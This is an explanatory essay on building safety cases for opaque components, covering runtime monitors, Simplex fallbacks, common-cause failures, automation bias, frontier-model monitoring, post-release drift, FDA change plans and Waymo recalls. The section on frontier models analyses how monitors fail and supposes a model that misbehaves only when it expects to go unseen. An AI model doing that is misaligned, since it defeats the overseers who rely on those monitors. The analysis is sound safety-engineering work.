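Testing cannot rule out that an opaque component will fail in use. Engineers can plan for this by adding a separate runtime monitor, which watches the component in operation, and a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour or safe state for when the component cannot be trusted. The safety case then depends less on the component and more on whether the monitor detects a failure in time.

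### A simple controller behind a complicated one

In run-time assurance, a simple system supervises a controller that nobody has fully verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a rescue in which the unverified controller was a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system called Auto GCAS then predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The same arrangement can supervise a neural network, because the supervising system checks the controller's commands and the state of the aircraft, not how the controller chose those commands.

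The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering, traces to work by Sha in 2001. A high-performance controller normally runs the system. When the system nears a limit, a monitor switches control to a less capable fallback that engineers can verify. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a similar scheme in the Boeing 777, which has a complex main controller and a second one, based on the older 747, meant to keep the aircraft within limits that the older design could handle.

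The switch has to act before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything but can no longer stop in time. Engineers therefore work out a recovery region, the set of conditions from which the fallback can still keep the system safe, and the switch hands control to the fallback before the system leaves that region.

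ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, covers run-time assurance systems. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the 2021 edition and its predecessor the first recommendations for certifying such systems. It considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks. Run-time assurance is attractive for a safety case because the proof concerns only the monitor, the switch and the fallback, so it gets no harder as the network grows and engineers need not repeat it after retraining.

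*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a smoother version flown on a modified F-16. The system mixes the pilot's command with the fallback's, and the fallback's share rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on height, g-force and permitted area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

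The fallback may be hard to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace that verification. Before accepting a command, the system checks that a safe plan would still exist afterwards. If not, it continues with the last plan that passed. The proof depends on this check, which needs an accurate model of how the aircraft moves.

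### An aircraft that steers by camera

These monitors work from quantities that instruments can measure, such as height. An aircraft that finds its position with a camera and a neural network is harder to monitor, because any error in the network's estimate carries over to a monitor that uses it. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) worked on this problem in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, using a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway.

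1. **Sensing.** The network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. The researchers trained it on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings.
2. **Normal control.** The controller tolerates errors of up to 1.3 metres and 7 degrees in these estimates. It chooses only movements that leave the aircraft able to brake to a stop within 6 metres of the centre line.
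3. **Monitoring.** A second network, an autoencoder, compresses each image and then reconstructs it. It has also learned only from clear mornings, so it tends to reconstruct rain, snow or darkness badly. A large reconstruction error therefore suggests that the image is unlike the training data.
4. **Takeover.** If the error passes a threshold, the aircraft brakes to a stop, using only its speed sensors.

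Invented figures can show how early the takeover must start. Suppose the aircraft is moving at 10 metres per second, 5 degrees off course, and needs one second to react before braking at 2 metres per second squared. It covers 10 metres before it brakes and 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres while braking. Over those 35 metres it drifts 35 × sin 5° = 3.05 metres sideways. Its estimated position may also be wrong by 1.3 metres, so the takeover has to start while the aircraft appears to be no more than 1.65 metres from the centre line.

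The researchers could not verify the autoencoder as they would ordinary code, so they set its threshold statistically. Suppose they record N runs in which the main network fails, and note the reconstruction error at each failure. If they set the alarm at the lowest of these values, it would have caught all N failures. The next failure escapes only if its value is lower still. If it comes from the same mix of conditions, it is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 values, so the chance that it escapes is at most

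1 / (N + 1)

With 99 recorded failures, the alarm should miss no more than one failure in 100. Limiting misses to one in 10,000 would require 9,999 recorded failures.

Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs to set the threshold and tested it on 900 others, in which the weather could get worse during the run. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, there were almost no false alarms. In the runs with a permitted miss rate of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that stopped would have left it if they had continued.

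These are good results, but they come from a simulator, and the guarantee would not hold with smoke across the runway if no recorded run included smoke. Another limitation is that the autoencoder detects unfamiliar images rather than wrong estimates, which are the hazard. The network can misread an ordinary image from a clear morning, and the autoencoder may then raise no alarm.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* advises against using machine learning in the monitor, because the monitor needs a higher degree of assurance than the learned sensor it guards. The autoencoder is itself a learned component, so using it as a monitor goes against this advice. Designers who need to monitor images may have little choice but to use a learned monitor, because nobody can write ordinary code that recognises every unfamiliar picture. Where a different instrument can measure the aircraft's position,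 designers can use it to build a monitor that they can verify.

Braking to a stop is a safe fallback on an empty runway, but a fallback can be dangerous in other situations. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its camera network fails, even if it is above a busy road. Their controller made the drone slow down before the road until it had found a path that would let it reach a safe landing place on one side or the other.

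### When one cause defeats both safeguards

Suppose a component fails once in 10,000 demands and its monitor misses one failure in 100. If the two are independent, the rate of uncaught failures is

0.0001 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million demands. But a pedestrian detector and a monitor that share a camera may both fail when low sun dazzles it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one cause that defeats two safeguards which the argument treats as independent. If 5% of the component's failures also defeat the monitor, and the monitor misses 1% of the others, the rate becomes

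0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.00000595

which is about six times worse. The table shows what happens when the monitor improves.

| Share of component failures that also defeat the monitor | Uncaught failures per million demands, monitor misses 1% of the rest | Uncaught failures per million demands, monitor misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
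| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |

Once the shared causes reach 5%, making the monitor ten times better removes only about a seventh of the uncaught failures. Engineers gain more by removing the shared causes, for example by giving the monitor its own sensor. *GURU* cites experience from nuclear power, where the main concern is a software fault common to every copy of a program. The established defence there is to use different designs.

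It is difficult to show by testing that a component and its monitor rarely fail together. To be 95% confident that the monitor misses at most one component failure in 100, a team needs to see it catch about 300 failures without a miss. If the component fails once in 10,000 demands, collecting 300 failures takes about 3 million demands. By the rule of three, the same 3 million demands with no system failures would be enough to show a failure rate of at most one in a million for the whole system, without any monitor statistics. A monitor therefore saves testing only if the team can provoke realistic component failures, or has a good engineering reason to expect the component and monitor to fail in different conditions.

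A good monitor does not make a bad component acceptable either. Hobbs and colleagues say that there must already be some confidence in the main controller, and that run-time assurance should add to it. In the example, a controller that failed once in ten demands would leave one uncaught failure in 1,000 demands, even with an independent monitor.

### The cost of false alarms

In a million demands, the component in the example fails 100 times and an independent monitor catches 99 of those failures. Suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the 999,900 demands the component handles correctly. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms and 99 true ones, so only 9% of its alarms are real.

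Whether this is acceptable depends on the consequences of the fallback. An aircraft that stops unnecessarily on a taxiway causes a delay. But if one false alarm in 1,000 led to a car being hit from behind, false alarms would cause one collision per million demands, the same rate as if every missed failure led to a collision. *The Assurance Monitor Pattern* (2020) adds that unnecessary interventions can make a stable system unstable. Engineers can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the monitor will then miss more real failures. A safety case should therefore report both rates for the same threshold.

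### People as monitors

Many systems depend on a person as the last monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes a flight-test arrangement in which one module filters a neural network's commands and a second switches to a safety pilot's controls if the aircraft exceeds a limit. The pilot can also take over at any time. A safety pilot is attentive and trained for the task, but someone who checks alarms all day may stop taking them seriously if nine in ten are false.

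People are also poor at catching the errors of a system they trust. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion against the evidence or one's own judgement. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion. With each X-ray, the radiologists saw a rating that supposedly came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten ratings were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

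| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the X-rays correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a good product's would be, so the percentages may not apply to a clinic. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, since readers would have less reason to be suspicious. A safety case that assumes an expert will catch 99 of every 100 AI errors needs evidence from the actual task.

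The strongest evidence that people and an opaque component can work well together also comes from mammography. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening X-ray, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports that several countries struggle to do this because they have too few experienced radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or reading with AI support. The software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the software's results as they read.

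The researchers first checked that radiologists were not finding fewer cancers under the new arrangement. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the standard group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. They recalled 2.2% of women for further tests, compared with 2.0% in the standard group, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

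Later results were better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, a 29% increase, while radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this could be due to chance. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

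The software in this trial had limited authority, which EASA would class as assistance. It could remove the second reader but could not clear a woman by itself. In Norwegian screening data, the version used in MASAI scored 12.9% of the cancers found by screening below 10. If the software had cleared those women alone, screening would have missed about one in eight of the cancers it found. If one radiologist also read those women's mammograms and found a hypothetical 80% of the cancers, the loss would fall to 2.6%. The developer has to show only that the software and its radiologists do at least as well as two radiologists, which is much easier than showing that the software can replace both.

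The trial also avoided having to estimate common causes, because it measured the cancers that the whole arrangement found. Any automation bias among the radiologists already affected that result. Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, instead kept the two judgements separate by not showing the radiologists the software's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how a high software score sent an examination to a joint review even if neither radiologist had picked it out.

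### How developers monitor frontier models

Frontier developers use classifiers and other models as monitors. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a multi-stage system in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check the model's actions and any available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

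OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams and expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The company requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and since August for all use of Astra with tools. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI was not running the monitoring on the model involved in that summer's incident because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

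OpenAI later extended the monitoring to customers' use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. By October the internal system had four automated layers followed by a human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) says the company's tests of the system include recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current traffic. These tests matter because a safety case needs the monitor's miss rate. In March, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI could not yet confidently measure that rate on open-ended real traffic. The company also said the system had found cases that people would probably have overlooked.

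After each reply, Anthropic asks Claude whether the conversation is harmful and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The method takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation, and since June it has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

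False alarms are a much bigger problem here. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful by the classifier's standard, a million conversations include 100 harmful ones. Self-assessment would flag 78 of them, along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so people would have to rely mainly on the priority score to choose which conversations to read. The 78% figure also comes from comparing two automated judgements, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both miss.

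### What the Simplex design needs and a frontier model lacks

Auto GCAS checks a simple property: whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. No comparable property separates a frontier model's harmful actions from its harmless ones. Sending a file to an outside address may be theft or part of the job, depending on who asked for it and why. Judging which it is requires understanding the task, so developers use language models as monitors, but engineers cannot verify a language model the way they would verify a height check.

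Using a language model also makes it harder to provide a monitor that differs in kind from the component. A model that misses a dangerous request when replying may miss it again when assessing the conversation. Zhang and colleagues sensibly treat self-assessment as one of several layers, but the layers may share training data and blind spots. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), a telecoms engineer argues that one AI system should generate the code and another its guardrails, just as developers should not test their own work. A model from another company would be more independent, though it may have learned from much of the same public text. Until somebody measures how often the two models fail together, a reviewer should not multiply their miss rates.

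The Simplex design also relies on **a fallback that leads to a safe state in time**, such as an aircraft stopped on a runway. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Stopping prevents further harm but does not recover data the model has already sent, and an agent that stops halfway through changing a database may leave it broken. The instruction can also come late. If the alert takes 30 minutes and the human check takes another 30, an agent that issues one command every five seconds will have issued 720 commands before the instruction comes.

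Finally, the design assumes that **the component does not try to evade the monitor**. That holds for a camera network, but a frontier model may know that developers monitor it, much as it may recognise a test. In the worst case, a model with aims of its own would misbehave only when it expected the monitor to miss it. The shared fraction would then approach 100%, and the uncaught failure rate would rise from one in a million to one in 10,000, the same as with no monitor. Nobody has shown that current models behave this way in general, and monitors still catch careless or accidental misbehaviour. But the developer cannot rule out the worst case by measuring the monitor on ordinary failures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a miss rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

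### Narrow uses where the design carries over

The Simplex design still works when ordinary software can check a model's output before it takes effect. In *GURU*, AI agents propose solutions, and a validated solver, an orbit calculation or a collision-avoidance algorithm provides the trusted alternative. A rules engine chooses between them. The design also works for a model that writes mathematical proofs for a proof checker, since the checker rejects a wrong proof and only time is lost. It works for the refund limits in the earlier bus company example too, because separate code enforces them whatever the model outputs.

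Some containment measures come close to this pattern even for the most capable models. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains models in an environment without internet access, and the system automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Detecting a connection is much simpler than judging whether an action is harmful, and network equipment can do it without a language model. The developer still has to show that the check covers every route out and that the system stops the work early enough.

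A developer can also hold back a chatbot's reply until a classifier has approved it. The fallback is a refusal, so any harmful text the classifier catches never reaches the user. This is easier to justify than stopping an agent after it has acted. The classifier's miss rate still matters, though, and a needless refusal can harm someone who urgently needs an answer. A company can get some of the same benefit with agents by making them work on a copy of the data and requiring approval before any change becomes permanent. Approval does little good if a tired reviewer accepts everything, so it works best for changes that are few, short and easy to check.

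## Keeping the case true after release

Engineers write a safety case for one version of a system, using evidence from the conditions at the time of testing. After release, the company updates the system and the conditions around it change. A case that was sound at release can therefore become wrong within months, even if nobody has made a mistake.

### Why evidence about an opaque component expires

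A programmer who edits one line of the brake controller can trace which requirements that line serves and repeat the tests for them. Retraining the pedestrian detector can change every weight, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours have changed. In a test with 1,000 pedestrians, the old version might miss ten and the new version eight, but five of those eight could be people the old version detected, so some earlier results would no longer hold.

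Evidence can also become outdated while the weights stay the same, because the conditions in which the component operates can change. Engineers call this drift. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner whose images have a different contrast, or electric scooters may become common in a city where they were rare when the team collected its data.

### From a watched assumption to a renewed case

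The operation-phase clause of ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to set up field monitoring before release. After release, the manufacturer must look for hazards and triggering conditions that its analysis missed, and for changes that affect its assumptions, such as a new traffic law. If the risk has become unreasonable, the manufacturer must reduce it and repeat the affected parts of the analysis. Monitoring continues the search for unknown hazardous scenarios while the public is exposed to them.

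The first step is to choose which assumptions to monitor, ideally those where a small change would overturn the conclusion. In the earlier driverless example, the detector missed 0.30% of pedestrians in low sun and 0.033% in other light, and the limit was 0.08% overall. The next step is to calculate how far each assumption can change before the argument fails.

| Assumption | What the company records | Value at which the argument fails |
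|---|---|---|
| 5% of encounters happen in low sun | Sun angle at each encounter | 17.5% |
| The car has one encounter per 10,000 hours | Encounters across the fleet | 1.7 per 10,000 hours |
| The detector misses 0.047% of pedestrians | Pedestrians that only another sensor found | 0.08% |

Each value applies only if the others stay the same. The argument would fail if low sun were present in 10% of encounters and there were 1.4 encounters per 10,000 hours, although neither condition alone would make it fail. The company therefore needs to set its alarms well short of these values.

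An early alarm will sometimes be false. If a fleet normally averages five late detections a month and the alarm goes off at ten, chance alone will trigger it about once every 31 months. If the true rate doubles, the alarm has a 54% chance of going off in a given month and a 79% chance within two months.

When an alarm or an incident reveals a real problem, the company reports it where the law requires and limits the harm, often by narrowing the operating domain until a fix is ready. It then has to update the safety case by adding the new hazard, testing the corrected version and withdrawing any claim that depended on the old version. If no fix restores the argument, the company has to take the product off the market.

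### Changes the FDA can approve in advance

A medical device maker normally needs a new FDA submission for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which would make frequent retraining impractical. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a maker describe future changes in its original submission and make them without another review once the agency has authorised the plan.

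The plan has three parts: a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks, including how the changes affect one another. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update itself. The maker must set the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails because of the change itself, the maker records the failure and does not release that version. The FDA also asks whether there are criteria for returning devices to an earlier version.

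Changes must be specific and testable, and they must keep the device within its intended use. The agency's hypothetical examples illustrate these limits.

| Device | Change the plan can cover | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software | Use on phones whose cameras meet a stated specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
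| Feeding-tube checker | Higher sensitivity and more types of X-ray machine | Finding collapsed lungs as well |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for a named group of patients | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The patient monitor is the most useful example for opaque components. Retraining gave it an ability nobody had planned. The protocol has no test for that ability, so the maker cannot advertise it under the plan.

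### A retrained scan reader

Suppose a network finds 93% of brain bleeds, and the maker's plan allows retraining if sensitivity stays above 90%. The maker keeps a locked test set of 1,000 scans that show bleeding. A pass mark of 900 would be too low, because a version with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would pass about half the time. With a pass mark of 916, that version would pass only about 5% of the time, while one that still finds 93% of bleeds would pass about 96% of the time.

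This protection weakens each time the team uses the set. If the team tries ten versions with a true sensitivity of 90%, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Similar versions make similar mistakes, which lowers this figure somewhat. But the danger grows if the developers see which scans the network missed. They could adjust the network until it finds 20 of the 100 bleeds it missed. It would then score 920 and pass, but it would still miss one bleed in ten among new patients.

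The maker can allow for ten attempts by raising the pass mark to 925, which keeps the total chance of a wrong pass below 5%. The higher mark also reduces a good version's chance of passing to about 75% per attempt. The 5% limit holds only if developers learn nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. The FDA asks makers who plan to reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning about it.

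A locked test set also becomes outdated. If hospitals replace their scanners, a pass on the old images gives little assurance about images from the new scanners. The maker should add fresh scans on a schedule and run both the old and the new network on them, to tell whether a change in the score comes from the network or the data.

The comparison between versions also needs a fixed baseline, as it does for marginal risk. If each update is allowed to lower sensitivity by one percentage point, five updates can take it from 93% to 88%. The FDA therefore recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version.

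### Waymo and the school buses

A Waymo recall shows how an update can make an old feature dangerous. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights. Waymo's cars had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo told the American road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

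Field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, about a week after wide deployment. In October, engineers investigating a rise in these cases found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a correction that gave priority to staying still. In December, it decided to make the correction a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

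Waymo's tests before the August release had not revealed this interaction between a new prediction method and an older feature. The events were also rare. When it opened an investigation, NHTSA (2025) noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, 12 citations in seven weeks come to about one per 1.2 million miles, and a 100,000-mile road test would have had only about an 8% chance of including one. A staged test with a stationary bus would have been far more efficient, but only if someone had thought to repeat it after a change to the prediction software.

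In November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the correction had worked, because most of the recorded violations came after Waymo had finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Schools in Austin had documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

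At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. In January 2026 a car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A software change that makes the car wait cannot prevent this if a person can overrule it. A renewed safety case has to cover every route to the hazard, including errors by remote assistants.

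In other recalls in 2026, Waymo restricted its cars' operation before repairing them. After cars drove into standing water, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on the software, according to NHTSA (2026). After cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May, it restricted freeway driving, then updated its cars between 16 and 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A safety case should therefore treat a correction as a new claim that needs its own evidence.

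### Recalls of medical devices

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, after a median of 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one.

That threefold difference overstates what clinical studies achieve. After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated a one-year recall risk of 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for one with a study, and the ranges around these estimates were wide and overlapped. Whether the product included hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Many of these recalls may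 therefore have had little to do with a neural network. The most common type of problem among recalled devices was with how people used them.

An earlier study, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recall events, counting each device separately when a recall covered several. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the 182 events.

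A low rate of product recalls is only weak evidence that devices keep working. A self-driving car that passes a stopped school bus does so in front of cameras and witnesses, but a scan reader whose sensitivity drops from 93% to 88% clears five more of every 100 sick patients, and their later diagnoses may never be connected with the software. To detect such a drop, a hospital must have experts reread a sample of the scans the device cleared, or follow up with the patients.

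### Models that change every few months

Developers replace frontier models every few months, and change the models' tools and standing instructions more often. Half of the recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues had been on the market for more than 15 months before their recall. If a problem in a frontier model takes that long to appear, the developer may already have replaced the model, and will then have to establish whether its successor has the same problem.

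Experience with one version supports a claim about the next only if the developer can argue that the two are alike in the relevant respect. The obvious way is to give both versions the same requests. If the new version fails on none of n requests that the old one handled safely, the rule of three limits its new failures to 3/n. Its total failure rate is then at most

old rate + 3/n

Suppose the old version's record supports a failure rate of at most one in a million, and the comparison uses 100,000 requests. The limit for the new version is then 31 in a million, so the old record is almost useless as evidence. Keeping the limit near two in a million would take three million requests, as many as the original claim needed. The developer can avoid that much testing only with some other reason to believe that the two versions behave alike. Such a reason exists for separate safeguards, such as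 the bus company's refund limits, but seldom for the model itself.

Changing a model's tools can create a new hazard even if its weights stay the same. A model that gave harmless wrong answers about databases can delete a database once it has access. A developer could handle small changes of this kind with something like the FDA's plan, listing the permitted tools and a fixed set of tests for each. This would work poorly for new models, because developers release them largely for their new abilities and cannot list those abilities beforehand. Under the rule in the patient-monitor example, nearly every new frontier model would need a fresh review.

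Unlike the makers of most devices, the developer of a hosted model can return all users to an earlier version within hours, provided it has kept that version running and customers' products still work with it.

### Who must report incidents, and how fast

| Rule | What triggers a report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order for automated driving | Serious crashes, including any that involve a pedestrian | 5 days |
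| FDA rules for device makers | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
| California's SB 53, for frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |

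Waymo followed the reporting rule for cars in January 2026, after one of its cars struck a child near a school. The company told the regulator the same day and filed its formal report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026).

The frontier laws have comparable deadlines, but California's covers a narrower range of events. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, if someone dies or is injured. The main event it covers without requiring an injury is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

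An agent that broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone might therefore not count. The device rule is better for finding problems early because it covers malfunctions that have not yet harmed anyone. The car order has a gap like California's, since it covers crashes, and the cars that passed school buses hit no one. A frontier developer that wants its safety case to stay true should record near misses whether or not it has to report them. It also needs to record how much people use the model, because calculating a failure rate requires the number of uses as well as the number of incidents.

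### When anyone can download the weights

Waymo could correct its whole fleet in 12 days because it owned every car. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. It can release a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one, but it cannot update or delete the copies people have already downloaded. It usually cannot see how people use those copies, so it loses the field data that would reveal a problem. Users can also retrain the model to remove its refusals, and tests of the original version do not cover the retrained one.

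A plan to correct or withdraw the model cannot reduce the risk from copies of the published weights. On the day of release, the safety case therefore has to cover later misuse, including misuse with tools that do not exist yet. Offering the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights would reveal some dangerous abilities, but it would not show what people can do once they have removed the safeguards. Theft of the weights has the same consequences, so a case that relies on withdrawal also has to show that the weights are secure.

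A company building a narrow product benefits from downloaded weights because it can keep exactly the version it tested, whereas the provider of a hosted model may change or retire it. A hospital that runs its own copy still has to watch for drift in its patients and equipment, and find and install any corrections itself.

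## What explanations of the internals would add

Engineers can restrict a component, test it, monitor it and track it after release without understanding how it works. A safety case needs an explanation of the component's internals only when one of the case's claims would otherwise lack good evidence. That can happen when a person has to judge the component's advice, or when the component may behave differently in tests than in use.

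### Readable models and tested models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) distinguishes interpretable models, whose calculations a person can follow, from black boxes explained afterwards. An interpretable model might add up points for a patient's age and blood pressure. People often explain a black box with a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the two models agree in 90% of cases, the simpler one misdescribes the black box's calculation in at least the other 10%. Rudin expects such explanations to perpetuate bad practice and wants developers to build interpretable models from the start. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson doubt that a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box, and complain that most developers never try to do without one.

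A well-known case supports Rudin. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to admit could have sent these patients home. The researchers preferred a less accurate model they could read, because they could correct the weight it gave to asthma.

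The main counterargument is that medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from breast cancer patients, believing this made recurrence less likely, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Where people understand causes so poorly, a tested result can be more reliable than the theory behind it, and choosing a less accurate model because it is readable can lead to deaths. The asthma problem can also be fixed without reading the model. The network predicted deaths under the usual care, so a precise statement of its intended use would have ruled out using it to decide who needs that care.

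Testing can settle part of this dispute for a particular product. Suppose a readable model misses 12 of every 100 sick patients and a network misses 9. The readable model is safer only if clinicians who follow its reasoning catch at least four more of its misses than of the network's. A developer who chooses the network should therefore report how well the best readable alternative performed. This demand is reasonable for a model that uses a few laboratory results, but harder to meet for a pedestrian detector, because individual pixels mean nothing to a reader.

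### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Researchers disagree about the value of explaining single outputs. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network. A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the network found there, and doctors tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. Babic and colleagues, whose paper HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* summarises, point out that the opaque function still makes the decision, even when an explanation accompanies it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even an approximate explanation can help users understand a system and make clinicians working with AI more accurate.

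Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some clinicians saw heat maps with the AI predictions. Some predictions were deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

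| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard predictions | +2.9 |
| Standard predictions with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased predictions | −11.3 |
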